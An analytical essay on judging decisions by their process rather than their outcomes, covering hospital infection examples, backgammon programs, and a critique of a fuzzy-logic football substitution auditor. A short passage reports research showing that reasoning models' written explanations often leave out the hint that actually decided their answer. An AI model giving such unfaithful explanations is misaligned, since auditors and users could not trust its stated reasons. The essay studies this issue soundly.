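A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on moral luck, is that a bad result is some evidence of a poor decision, because poor decisions lead to bad results more often than sound ones do. Hershey and Baron themselves raised a version of this objection in 1992. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

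Suppose that 20% of decisions in a hospital are poor, and that bad results follow 15% of poor decisions and 5% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a decision was poor, given one bad result, is

P(poor | bad result) = (0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.07 ≈ 43%

So a reviewer who knows only that a decision turned out badly is right to become more suspicious of it, but not to conclude that it was poor. Of 1,000 decisions in this hospital, 70 turn out badly, and 40 of those 70 were sound, so a reviewer who treats every bad result as proof of a poor decision will be wrong more often than right. A good result is hardly any evidence of a sound decision, since it lowers the chance of a poor one only from 20% to 18%. Bad results are a reasonable guide to which files to review first, but a hospital that reviews no others will miss 170 of its 200 poor decisions, because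 those turned out well.

Once the reviewer opens the file, the result matters less. An auditor who knows the information state, the action and the normative standard already knows whether the decision was poor, so the result has nothing left to add:

P(poor | information, action, result) = P(poor | information, action)

Economists similarly conclude that punishing people for bad luck makes no sense when their effort is visible, as *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* explains. If effort is hidden, punishing bad results can be worthwhile, but only as a second-best incentive.

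In practice, auditors rarely know everything the clinician knew. Suppose that half of the clinicians who wait at a recorded risk of 10% have noticed something reassuring that they didn't write down, which lowers the risk to 4% and makes waiting the right choice. The other half have no such reason. If the patient is later found to be infected, the chance that the clinician had no good reason to wait rises from 50% to 71%, so the outcome is evidence about what the clinician knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, which is why they told their raters everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Auditors can rely less on the outcome when clinicians keep better notes.

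AI systems that learn from their own records can also judge a decision by its outcome. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models 256 invented tasks, each with two tools whose past success rates were on record. After a scripted run in which the more reliable tool failed by chance, the model wrote a lesson for future use. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson alongside the full record and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. Most of the effect came from tasks where the failure might have meant the tool had broken, because the record did not state that failures were independent. A smaller effect remained where the record ruled this out. Telling the model to judge the choice on what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Instead using the same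 instructions after successes and failures, and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

### Why the standard needs outcomes

The other condition is that the auditor trusts the standard, and only outcomes can justify much of that trust. If the 10% forecast is right, about 10 of every 100 such patients will be infected, give or take 3. One infection is therefore almost no evidence about the forecast, but 25 infections among 100 patients would show that it was far too low. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards, noting that you learn something about a mystery deck by drawing from it, but nothing about an ordinary deck by drawing from it with replacement.

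Suppose the hospital discovers that 12% of the patients with a recorded risk of 5% were infected. Its standard called for waiting with these patients when it should have called for treating them. The clinicians who waited decided well on the information they had, unless they had reason to doubt the forecast. The hospital should correct the forecast without changing the clinicians' records.

A standard based on past results is uncertain, which limits what an audit can conclude. In American football, a team on fourth down must choose between kicking the ball and risking possession on one more play. Analysts had estimated the chance of winning with each option and argued that coaches kick too often. In *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), statisticians resampled the data from past games to see how much such estimates could vary, and found far fewer obvious decisions than analysts had thought.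 Similarly, if a clinician waits when the estimated risk is 7% and the threshold for acting is 6.7%, an audit probably cannot show that waiting was an error, and it should be able to return "too close to call".

### Information the person should have sought

A person can make a good decision given what she knows and still be at fault for not knowing more. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby concentrated oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. He believes the treatment is safe, but a medical journal article he should have read warns against it. Auditors would reward him for not reading if they considered only what he knew, but they would have to fault nearly everyone if they considered everything that anyone could have found out.

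It helps to treat the search for information as a separate decision and judge it, too, by its expected value beforehand. Suppose the clinician with the 10% patient could order a rapid test that is always right but causes 0.5 units of harm through delay. If she tests first and treats only if the patient is infected, the expected harm is 0.5 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.7 units. Treating at once is the best choice without a test, but its expected harm is 2 units, 1.3 more than testing first. Waiting without testing adds 2.3 units, of which 1.3 come from not testing and 1 from waiting instead of treating. If testing caused more than 1.8 units of harm in total, it would be better to treat at once.

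People tend to credit poor decisions and fault sound ones. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%, so the X-ray can't change what they do. On the scale from −30 to 30, raters gave the physician who ordered it 16.8 when there was no cancer and 11.2 when there was. They gave the physician who rightly skipped it −1.0 and −9.3, respectively.

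Even when a test is needed, judgments about its omission depend on luck. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 Dutch supervisors to grade trainee doctors in six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The case ended either with the antibiotics working and the diagnosis proving correct, or with the patient getting worse and turning out to have a clot. Across the six cases, the average grade was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, with a pass mark of 6. The trainees had failed to consider or test for the alternative diagnosis in both versions, so the supervisors were arguably too lenient after good outcomes rather than too harsh after bad ones. A bad result makes the need for the missing test seem obvious,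 so an auditor who knows the result should be especially careful to estimate what the test was worth beforehand.

### Tracing a poor decision to its source

To prevent another poor decision, people need to know where the first went wrong. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) divide the process into four steps. At each step, a decision-maker can lose some of the value that an ideal one would have obtained. She starts with beliefs about how common each state is (prior loss), takes in new information (receiver loss), updates her beliefs (updating loss) and chooses an action (optimisation loss).

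Suppose the 10% risk in the infection example comes from a blood test. Of patients like this one, 4% have an infection. The test is positive for 80% of those who have one and for 30% of those who don't, so a positive result raises the risk from 4% to 10%. A clinician whose patient tests positive might wait for any of these reasons:

| Source of loss | What went wrong | The risk she believes |
|---|---|---|
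| Prior | She thinks that 2% of such patients are infected | 5.2% |
| Receiver | She misreads the positive result as negative | 1.2% |
| Updating | She reads the result correctly but gives it too little weight | 5% |
| Optimisation | She gets the risk right but doesn't weigh the harms properly | 10% |

In every row the record shows that she waited and the audit finds a loss of 1 unit, but the remedies differ. Better figures on local infection rates would help in the first case and a clearer display in the second. In the third, the system could do the calculation for her. A more accurate forecast would not help the clinician in the last row, who already has the right one. To tell these cases apart, the hospital would have to ask clinicians for their own estimate of the risk before they act. If she wrote down 10%, the fault lies in the choice, but if she wrote down 5%, it lies somewhere earlier,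 and finding out where takes more questions. Hullman and colleagues say that measuring the four losses without bias is still largely an open problem.

She may also have misunderstood the task, for example by thinking the hospital mainly wanted her to use fewer antibiotics. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a person's decision flawed only if they gave the person enough information to work out the best one, including how decisions would be scored. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 gave participants that information in even one test condition. Hospitals can make the same mistake. A clinician who never learned that her hospital counts an untreated infection as 30 units of harm has not necessarily reasoned badly if she used a different number.

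### Backgammon, where programs separate skill from luck

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board. Both can see the whole position, the dice are fair, and the aim is to win points, so hardly anything about the decision is hidden from an auditor. Programs such as GNU Backgammon estimate the equity of each position, which is the average number of points a player can expect to win from it. They can then score the luck of the rolls separately from the player's decisions.

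Suppose a player's equity is 0.10 before she rolls. She rolls a double six. The best move would raise her equity to 0.45, but she makes one that raises it to 0.37. The program records 0.35 points of good luck and an error of 0.08. The error stays the same even if she wins the game, and players routinely win matches in which they made larger errors than their opponents. Over many games, luck averages out to about zero while errors add up, so players measure skill by their average error per decision.

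Even here the two conditions for ignoring outcomes hold only approximately. The program usually assumes a strong opponent. A player who knows that her opponent panics under pressure may do better with a move that the program counts as an error, and her knowledge isn't visible on the board. The equities are also estimates. A program checks one by playing the position out a thousand times or more with new dice rolls and averaging the results.

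Checks of this sort have overturned expert opinion in backgammon. With opening rolls such as a four and a one, strong players used to leave a piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to secure it on the next turn. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro trained through self-play, rated a less risky move higher. Repeated play-outs supported that rating, and most tournament players switched to the less risky move. An auditor who relied on the best experts in 1985 would have marked that move as a mistake, and no single game could have shown that the auditor was wrong.

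## An axiomatic definition of prescriptive AI and its test in football

Farias and Moratori want to audit decisions whose alternatives cannot be tested, such as a football coach's choice to take off a striker in the 58th minute. A backgammon program can check its advice by playing a position out a thousand times, but nobody can replay the match with the striker still on the pitch. Farias and Moratori set down axioms for what an audit may take into account, derive theorems from them, and apply a football system to matches from the 2018 World Cup.

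*AI-Assisted Game Management Decisions* (Farias, 2025) presented the football system as an aid for coaches. *Auditing Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments via Prescriptive AI* (Passos and Moratori, 2025; Passos and Farias are the same person) then recast it as an audit of human judgment. The axioms came afterward, so the matches illustrate them more than they test them.

### Four axioms

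Farias and Moratori define prescriptive AI as systems whose main function is to audit, justify and support people's decisions under uncertainty. The definition excludes systems that only forecast or that act on their own. Let *s* be the information state when the person chooses, *A(s)* the actions open to her at that moment, *N* the normative standard, and *f(a, s, N)* the score that the standard gives to action *a*. In simplified notation, the axioms are:

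| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome decoupling | What happens afterwards does not change the score | *f(a, s, N)* is the same whatever outcome follows |
| Explicit justification | Each recommendation follows from a stated standard, for reasons a person can read | *a\** is the action in *A(s)* with the highest *f(a, s, N)*, and *N* is explicit |
| Evaluation by state | Decisions made on the same information get the same score | if *s₁ = s₂*, then *f(a, s₁, N) = f(a, s₂, N)* |
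| Contestability | The person can reject the recommendation and dispute its grounds | she may choose any *a* in *A(s)*, including one other than *a\** |

Contestability means that the clinician in the infection example can still wait, and can argue that the hospital has assigned the wrong value to the harm of treatment. In this notation, the first axiom follows from the third, because a score that depends only on what was known at the time cannot depend on later events.

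The set *A(s)* contains only actions that are feasible, permitted and possible to carry out at the time, so an auditor can't fault a clinician for not giving a drug that the pharmacy had run out of. The first axiom applies only where chance affects the result. If an action fully determines its result, as when a manager assigns salespeople to territories at known costs, Farias and Moratori let the auditor judge the decision by its result. An audit can also find that a decision was right but late, which is the usual complaint about substitutions in football.

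Most decision analysts would accept all this, except perhaps the demand for readable reasons. The theorems are more contentious because Farias and Moratori use them to argue that whole families of machine learning methods cannot produce a prescriptive system.

### Imitation, bias and noise

One theorem concerns imitation, which means training a model to reproduce people's past decisions. Farias and Moratori argue that such a model cannot avoid the systematic errors in its training data without an external standard.

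A model trained to imitate human decisions will reproduce bias, an error that most people make in the same direction. Suppose 70% of clinicians wait when a patient has a 10% risk of infection, because they underrate infections. A model that learns the most common choice will wait every time, and more data of the same kind will only increase its confidence. It will also do worse than the clinicians, because 30% of them correctly treat these patients.

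Noise is different. It is variation in people's choices that has no good reason behind it, as when a clinician treats on Monday and waits with an identical patient at the end of a long Friday. If 60% of choices are right and the rest are slips of this sort, a model that learns the most common choice will be right every time. With the usual harms, 2 for treating and an expected 3 for waiting, the two cases look like this:

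| | Share of clinicians who treat | Clinicians' average harm | Harm if a model copies the most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 60% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Mostly bias | 30% | 2.7 | 3.0 |

A model that instead chose each action as often as the clinicians did would match their average in both rows, so it would keep their noise as well as their bias.

Hospital records will usually contain both kinds of error. The majority may be right about common infections and wrong about rare ones, so copying the majority would help some patients and harm others. Records of choices alone cannot show which patients would be helped, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60% are right or wrong. This part of the theorem still holds, and it is a good reason to want an outside standard.

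The proof assumes that the prescriptive system has the correct utility and scores both systems by that utility, so the theorem does not establish that a prescriptive system will do better than an imitator in practice. A real hospital might enter the wrong numbers. If it entered 10 units for the harm of an untreated infection when the true figure was 30, its system would put the expected harm of waiting at 1 unit and recommend waiting, while a system that imitated the noisy clinicians would correctly recommend treatment. Which system is better depends on whether the people who wrote the standard made worse mistakes than the people in the records.

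A corollary that puts a lower bound on the loss from imitation also contains an error, because it omits a probability factor. If a bias causes a loss of 1 unit for each patient it affects, and it affects a fraction *p* of patients, the average loss is *p* × 1. If the bias affects one patient in five, the average loss is only 0.2 units. The corrected corollary still implies that copying a bias causes a loss, but the loss may be small.

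A developer can also combine learned rules with an outside standard. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes an attempt to do so for kidneys from deceased donors. The researchers took 113 rules that their system had learned and asked an AI agent to find relevant clinical papers. The agent collected 18 research papers and two guidance papers, then recommended for each rule keeping the action, doing the opposite, or sending the case to a physician because the evidence was mixed. The researchers did not fix in advance how the agent should rate evidence, so the outside standard was partly the agent's own judgment. They call the exercise exploratory, and clinical validation is still to come.

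Farias's evidence from football comes from *Tactically Maximize Game Advantage by Predicting Football Substitutions Using Machine Learning*, in which Mohandas, Ahsan and Haider (2023) trained several models on 51,738 substitutions from five European leagues. They labelled a substitution negative if the team's goal difference was worse at the end of the match than when the player came on, and positive otherwise. The models predicted this label from the time, the teams and the two players involved, and the best was right just over 70% of the time. Farias calls this a "predictive ceiling" and attributes it to the models learning to mimic coaches, including their biases. But the 70% measures how well the models could forecast the rest of a match, not how well a model can imitate a coach or what it would learn from one.

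### Whether a decision can have a correct label

Another theorem holds that when chance affects results, there are no correct labels from which a system could learn to prescribe. Farias and Moratori conclude that people must specify the standard, and that a system cannot learn the standard from outcomes or prove it right by performing well.

Once people have fixed the utilities, though, the labels follow from them. For example, any record with an infection risk above 6.7% is labelled "treat". A hospital could label ten thousand old records this way and train a model on them. This might be useful if the full calculation was slow, or if a panel of specialists had to apply the standard by hand and could label only a sample.

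A system can also learn more from outcomes than the theorem suggests, given enough of them. It could learn from a large randomised trial whether treating or waiting is the better policy, without a correct label for any single patient. It could not learn how much weight to give each harm, because that is a value judgment.

A narrower claim still holds, namely that one outcome is not enough to label a decision good or bad. Mohandas and colleagues labelled decisions this way, so a coach who makes a sensible change in the 60th minute gets a negative label if the goalkeeper lets in a weak shot in the 89th.

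### Does an auditor need to see inside the model?

The axioms on justification and contestability lead Farias and Moratori to rule out "black-box" models, whose workings people cannot read. They follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that explanations added afterwards to such a model can misrepresent how it reached its output. They also argue that if a coach took off a star player on an opaque system's recommendation and the team then lost, people might suspect that betting interests were behind the change, and the coach could not defend himself.

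But people can check a recommendation against a standard without knowing how the machine arrived at it. Given a risk of 10% and the agreed harms, "treat" is the right answer whether it came from a readable rule or a huge neural network. TD-Gammon was also a neural network, and the play-outs convinced players without anyone having to interpret the network.

An auditor who cannot recompute the answer in each case can test the system's behaviour across many cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the system complies with the rule unless there is convincing enough evidence that it does not. The audit's tolerance is how often the auditor will accept wrongly condemning a compliant system. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, the evidence can come from a tool's behaviour on historical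 or test data, so the auditor may never see the code.

A test of this sort does little to help a rejected applicant dispute her own case. To do that, she needs the facts the system relied on, the forecast it made from them, and the weight it gave each outcome. A hospital can provide all of these even if its model is opaque, as long as someone can redo the ranking. Disputing a recommendation is hardest when the forecast itself is opaque. A clinician who doubts a network's 10% forecast can check how its forecasts turned out for similar patients, but she cannot identify the step where it went wrong for this one. The case for requiring readable models is therefore good when each recommendation has to be open to challenge, but weaker when the aim is only to make an audit possible.

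Language models complicate this because they can write out reasons for anything they recommend, and those reasons may not be the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates for newer models may be quite different, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

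How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. If a model recommends treatment and cites the 10% risk and the harms, the clinician can check whether that argument is sound without knowing what went on inside the model. The stated reason is much less useful for predicting what the model will recommend for the next patient, and it can't show whether the recommendation depended on something it shouldn't, such as the patient's insurance. To find that out, an auditor has to change the insurance status in the record and see whether the recommendation changes.

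### How the football auditor works

The football system is readable in the sense Farias and Moratori want. It uses fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with descriptions, such as "tired" or "poor", that can be true to a degree.

Farias divides each match into five-minute slices, and the system scores each outfield player in every slice. A weighted count of his recorded actions, such as passes, shots, duels and interceptions, makes up 80% of the score, and his importance in the team's passing network makes up the other 20%. The system averages a player's scores over his time on the pitch so far and ranks that average against others in his position, giving a percentile between 0 and 1. An average is fairer than a running total, which only grows with time and would put a tired starter above a lively substitute.

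About fifteen rules then adjust for the player's recent trend, minutes played, age, yellow cards, goals, assists and position. One rule, for instance, raises the priority of taking off a forward whose percentile is low and who hasn't scored. "Low" is fully true up to the 10th percentile and not true at all from the 35th, so at the 20th it is true to a degree of 0.6. A rule counts for more the truer its conditions are. The system combines the rules' conclusions into one modifier between −100 and 100 and calculates

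priority = 100(1 − percentile) + 0.25 × modifier

It then limits the result to between 0 and 100. A midfielder at the 20th percentile starts with a priority of 80. A modifier of +50 from the rules raises this to 92.5, and Farias and Moratori call anything above 90 critical. Most of the priority comes from the percentile, since the modifier can add or subtract at most 25 points.

A coach can follow each of these steps and still have no reason to accept the result. A percentile is relative, so if a match has eight defenders, one of them must come last even if all eight play superbly. The average is also slow to react. Suppose a defender spends an hour at the 60th percentile and then plays so badly that he spends ten minutes at the 10th. His average percentile over the slices is then 0.53, and his baseline priority rises only from 40 to 47. The rule for rapid decline doesn't help, because it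 requires a percentile that is already low.

A more serious problem may be that the system uses information from after the moment being judged. Farias writes that the final stage of data preparation ranks players within each match and position, but does not mention ranking each slice separately. If the code matches this description, a player's percentile at half-time depends partly on how he and others played in the second half. The coach could not have known that, and an auditor who used it would violate the first axiom. Farias has published the code, so anyone can check.

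### Brazil against Belgium

Farias's main case is the 2018 World Cup quarter-final between Brazil and Belgium. Brazil were 2–0 down at half-time and lost.

| Player | Priority for substitution | What his coach did |
|---|---|---|
| Willian, Brazil | 72.0 just before half-time, fourth in the team | Took him off at half-time |
| Gabriel Jesus, Brazil | 99.1 at 55–60 minutes | Took him off after 58 minutes |
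| Paulinho, Brazil | 93.1 by 65 minutes | Took him off after 73 minutes |
| Fagner, Brazil | 100 from 45 to 85 minutes | Kept him on |
| Romelu Lukaku, Belgium | Highest in the team from 35 minutes, 100 by 75 | Took him off after 87 minutes |
| Nacer Chadli, Belgium | Below 50 | Took him off injured after 83 minutes |

Jesus is the clearest success. Brazil's striker had no goals or assists and only 12 touches in 58 minutes, and the system recommended substituting him at about the same time as the coach, Tite, decided to. It's hard to say how much credit the system deserves, since a spectator could also see that Jesus was barely involved.

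Farias discusses Fagner, the right-back, most. He attributes the system's maximum priority for Fagner to consistently poor performance and exposure to Belgium's winger Eden Hazard. He and Moratori explain Tite's inaction as status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. But none of the system's inputs describes the opponent, so it cannot have detected any danger from Hazard. The rule about defenders with yellow cards cannot have contributed either, because Fagner didn't have one until the 90th minute. Farias's first table of results lists fatigue as the main reason, and the later paper changes this to "critical risk".

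Tite also had only three substitutions in normal time under the rules of that World Cup. He had used them all by the 73rd minute, so taking Fagner off was not in *A(s)* for the last twelve minutes of his supposed critical period. Before that, Tite would have had to give up one of his other changes, and a coach who needs two goals has a fair reason to replace a forward before a defender. Making three changes in 28 minutes doesn't suggest much attachment to the status quo. The inputs also don't include the score or the players on the bench.

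Farias and Moratori interpret Lukaku's case as outcome bias. He set up Belgium's second goal in the 31st minute, then hardly touched the ball, and they argue that the memory of the assist kept him on the pitch for another 50 minutes. His coach, Roberto Martínez, may have had a different reason. A striker whose team is ahead can help by staying upfield, because defenders have to stay back to mark him and cannot join the attack. The data cover only what players do with the ball or in a contest for it, so a run that pulls two defenders out of position is not recorded. The last slice with any recorded activity by Lukaku ended around the 75th minute, though he played until the 87th. The system would give him 100 whether he was idle or doing his job.

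The system anticipated every substitution in the match except that of Chadli, who was injured. No one could expect it to anticipate an injury, but Farias and Moratori even count the miss as "crucial validation", because it shows that the system doesn't flag everyone late in a match. They had already counted agreement with Tite over Jesus as support for the system, and disagreement over Fagner as evidence of Tite's bias. It is hard to see what could have happened in this match that they would have counted against the system.

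### A yellow card as evidence

The argument relies heavily on Fagner's yellow card in the 90th minute. Farias says the card validates the system's logic on disciplinary risk, and he and Moratori repeat the point in the paper that sets out the axioms. But the card is an outcome, and under the first axiom an outcome cannot make Tite's decision better or worse.

They could reply that the card is evidence about the rules, not about Tite. Outcomes can be evidence about the rules, but only across many cases. In Farias's data about 17% of defenders get a yellow card, so even a meaningless warning would be "confirmed" about one time in six. A proper check would compare how often high-priority defenders later got a card with how often the other defenders did. The dataset's 1,941 matches should be enough for this.

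The newspaper ratings that Farias uses as outside confirmation have a similar weakness. He reports that *Gazeta do Povo* gave its lowest marks in the Brazilian team to the same four players his system had flagged: Jesus (2.5), Willian (3.0), Paulinho (3.5) and Fagner (4.0). Journalists wrote these ratings after Brazil had been knocked out of the tournament, with the result in mind. Fagner's mark was the highest of the four, although the system had ranked him the most urgent to remove. The article's headline, as given in the reference list, names Fernandinho and Jesus as the worst players, but Fernandinho is not one of the four.

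### Who validated the rules?

No coach or panel of experts appears to have approved the rules before Farias used them to judge coaches. In *AI-Assisted Substitution Decisions*, Farias (2025) says he based an earlier set mainly on public statements by the coach Pep Guardiola, along with patterns in the data, and he leaves feedback from coaches for later work. Two of the three news items he cites are about matches in which Guardiola made no substitutions, and the third reports that he made fewer than any other Premier League coach. Even if Guardiola's explanations are excellent, Tite and Martínez had not agreed to be judged by his standard. Farias and Moratori acknowledge that the rules might need recalibrating for teams with a different style of play.

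The earlier paper also has the only comparison of the scores with coaches' decisions across many matches. In 46,897 player appearances, players whom coaches took off had an average priority of 4.48 out of 10, slightly below the 4.68 of those who stayed on. Farias points out that he measured priority at the end of each player's time on the pitch, when those who stayed on had usually played 90 minutes and so scored as more tired. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means the comparison cannot support the system either. A fair comparison would use the scores at the moment of each substitution, but he left that outside the scope of the paper.

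Farias and Moratori later extended the analysis to 25 World Cup matches and 9,152 decision windows, each covering one player for five minutes. The windows are far from independent, since the same player appears in up to 18 per match and his average carries over from one to the next. They report mostly individual results. Coutinho's and Marcelo's priorities stayed near zero, Jesus's climbed in several matches, and Paulinho's passed 90 against Serbia some minutes before he came off. They do not report how many players passed 90, or how many of those stayed on. Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell whether a critical signal is a rare warning that coaches usually come to agree with or something that happens to several players in every match.

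In the same 25 matches, they call the substitution that brought on Fernandinho against Switzerland ineffective because his priority stayed high afterwards. That judges the coach's choice by what followed it. They also say the human "overrode" the system in Fagner's case, and take this as a sign that prescriptive AI leaves authority with the expert. But Farias ran the system on the match seven years after it was played, so Tite had no advice to override.

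The existing data would allow a better test. Someone could fix the rules in advance, run them on matches that played no part in designing them, and compare how teams fared after removing a flagged player with how similar teams fared after keeping one. *When do Risky Substitutions Improve Match Outcomes?* (Gur Ali and Yilmaz, 2023) shows that substitutions can be studied on this scale. It applied causal machine learning to 75,000 substitutions from six leagues to estimate when taking a risk improves match outcomes. Even if the rules did well, the test would cover only part of the coach's decision, because the priority score ranks the players on the pitch, not their possible replacements.

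## What counts as the best action when outcomes are uncertain

An auditor judging the infection decision needs figures for the harms, a probability of infection and an attitude to risk. With a harm of 2 for treatment, 30 for an untreated infection and a 10% risk of infection, the expected harm of treatment was 1 unit lower than that of waiting, so a clinician who waited had made the worse choice. A reasonable change to any one of these inputs can reverse that judgment.

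### Whose values count

If a missed infection causes 15 units of harm instead of 30, waiting has an expected harm of 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, compared with 2 for treatment, so the clinician who waited was right. Hospital records can show how long patients with missed infections stay ill, but not how many days of illness are as bad as a given side effect.

The patient has the best claim to decide that, since she will have either the illness or the side effects. But some of the harm falls on others, because heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. If treating this patient adds 1.5 units of expected harm to future patients, the total expected harm of treatment is 3.5 units and waiting is better, even though she would do better with the drug. It seems reasonable for the patient to weigh the harms that fall on her and for the hospital or a public body to weigh the rest, as long as the clinician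 knows both sets of figures before deciding.

If the hospital uses a commercial language model, the vendor may have done some of this weighing already. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave four models 20 management decisions with two options each. Two were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it gave different weights to the people affected. The leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In Park's mathematical model, reversing a recommendation that a system gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a departure from its usual behaviour as reversing one given 90% of the time. Some rigidity is desirable, because a model that anyone could persuade to change its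 recommendation would be dangerous. But a hospital that wants an audit to reflect its own values should write down its harm figures and have ordinary software rank the actions.

### When the probability is a range

Suppose the harms are still 2 and 30, but the clinician knows only that the risk lies between 5% and 10%. The expected harm of waiting is then between 1.5 and 3, and that of treatment is 2, so she cannot tell which option has the lower expected harm. Some decision theorists would insist that she settle on one probability. Treatment has the lower expected harm at the midpoint, 7.5%, but waiting does at 6%, and she may have no reason to prefer either figure.

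Several rules use the whole range. Maximin selects the action whose worst expected result is least bad. The worst expected result is 3 for waiting and 2 for treatment, so maximin selects treatment. Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a set of axioms for this rule in 1989.

Minimax regret instead favours the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. If the risk is 5%, treatment is 0.5 units worse than waiting, and if it is 10%, waiting is 1 unit worse than treatment. Waiting has the larger possible regret, so this rule also favours treatment. But if the range runs from 2% to 10%, waiting could cause as little as 0.6 units of harm, which would make treatment 1.4 units worse. Waiting's largest regret is still 1 unit, so minimax regret then favours waiting.

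A third approach is to permit any action that is best for at least one probability in the range.

| Rule | Risk between 5% and 10% | Risk between 2% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Treat | Treat |
| Minimax regret | Treat | Wait |
| Set of permissible actions | Either | Either |

Each rule has a drawback. Maximin ignores the lower end of the risk range, so it recommends treatment even if the risk is almost certainly tiny and only one doubtful study puts it at 7%. Minimax regret can change its ranking of two actions when a third becomes available, because regret is measured against the best available action, which may now be the third. The permissive rule lets a clinician treat one patient and wait with an identical one an hour later, and anyone who sets a wide enough range can use it to justify either choice.

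For an audit, the permissive rule still seems the fairest default, because it faults a clinician only for an action that no probability in the range would support. A hospital that wants more caution can adopt maximin, but it must tell its clinicians beforehand. Some sepsis research already considers several plausible treatments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) classified decisions as complex based partly on whether a model found at least four candidate treatment plans, or plans with widely differing doses.

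The same rules can handle values that nobody can determine exactly. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) studies treatments after which some patients die, so the records are not enough to fully determine the utility of treating them. It ranks policies for putting sepsis patients on ventilators by their worst-case regret compared with a benchmark policy. With one of the benchmarks, the resulting policy changed treatment for only a small group of patients.

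### Average harm and worst cases

Suppose the clinician knows that the risk of infection is exactly 5%. Waiting causes an average of 1.5 units of harm and treatment causes 2, so waiting is better on average. But in the worst tenth of cases, waiting causes an average of 15 units because half of those patients have an infection, while treatment still causes 2. Treatment is therefore better under a standard based only on the worst tenth of cases.

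Whether such caution is rational depends partly on what the units measure. If they are utilities in the strict sense, they already include the patient's dislike of risk, and adding more caution would count it twice. If they measure something like days of illness, her attitude to risk has to be considered separately. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble even when the units are strict utilities. Most decision theorists disagree, because someone who chooses this way can violate the axioms behind expected utility.

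How often the choice recurs also matters. If a hospital waits instead of treating 1,000 patients who each have a 5% risk, the total harm will be about 1,500 units, and about 99 times in 100 it will be below the 2,000 units from treatment. A hospital that cares about total harm therefore has little reason for caution, but each patient faces the gamble only once. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would have accepted a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets. By the same reasoning, a hospital cannot defend a different rule merely because it has many patients. It needs to say whether it is choosing for each patient or for the total.

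### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Expected utility counts a death from a drug the same as a death from the disease. Many people consider the death from the drug worse, in line with the medical maxim "first, do no harm". An auditor can account for this view by giving extra weight to any harm that the patient would have escaped if the clinician had done nothing.

In the infection example, 90% of patients have no infection, and treatment leaves them 2 units worse off than waiting would. For the other 10%, treatment reduces the harm from 30 units to 2, so they are better off. If harm that the clinician causes counts double, treatment has a weighted harm of 0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.8, compared with 3 for waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice. Any weight above about 1.6 has the same effect.

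This standard requires knowledge that is usually unavailable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with some disease survive untreated, and that 70 survive with either of two drugs. The first drug saves 10 who would have died and kills no one, while the second saves 25 and kills 15. The first drug is better by a harm-averse standard. But a randomised trial would show only the survival rates, which are the same for both drugs and are compatible with a drug that kills anywhere from 0 to 30 patients in 100. Doctors can sometimes tell that a drug caused a death, as with a severe allergic reaction, but otherwise the auditor can only place the number of deaths the drug caused within that range.

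The stronger objection is that the extra weight leaves patients worse off. When harm from treatment counts double, the hospital waits, and every hundred patients suffer about 300 units of harm instead of 200. A patient who doesn't yet know whether she is infected would presumably prefer the smaller harm. Which harm gets the extra weight also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If treatment is routine, withholding it can look like the act that causes the injury. A harm-averse standard is easier to defend when the person harmed did not consent or gets none of the benefit, as with future patients who face resistant bacteria.

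### Fourth down

American football is an unusually clean test case for these disputes because everyone agrees that the aim is to win, and thousands of games are on record. On fourth down, a team can punt, which sends the ball far away, or try to kick a field goal worth three points. If it "goes for it" instead, it must gain the rest of the required ten yards on that play or hand over the ball where the play ends.

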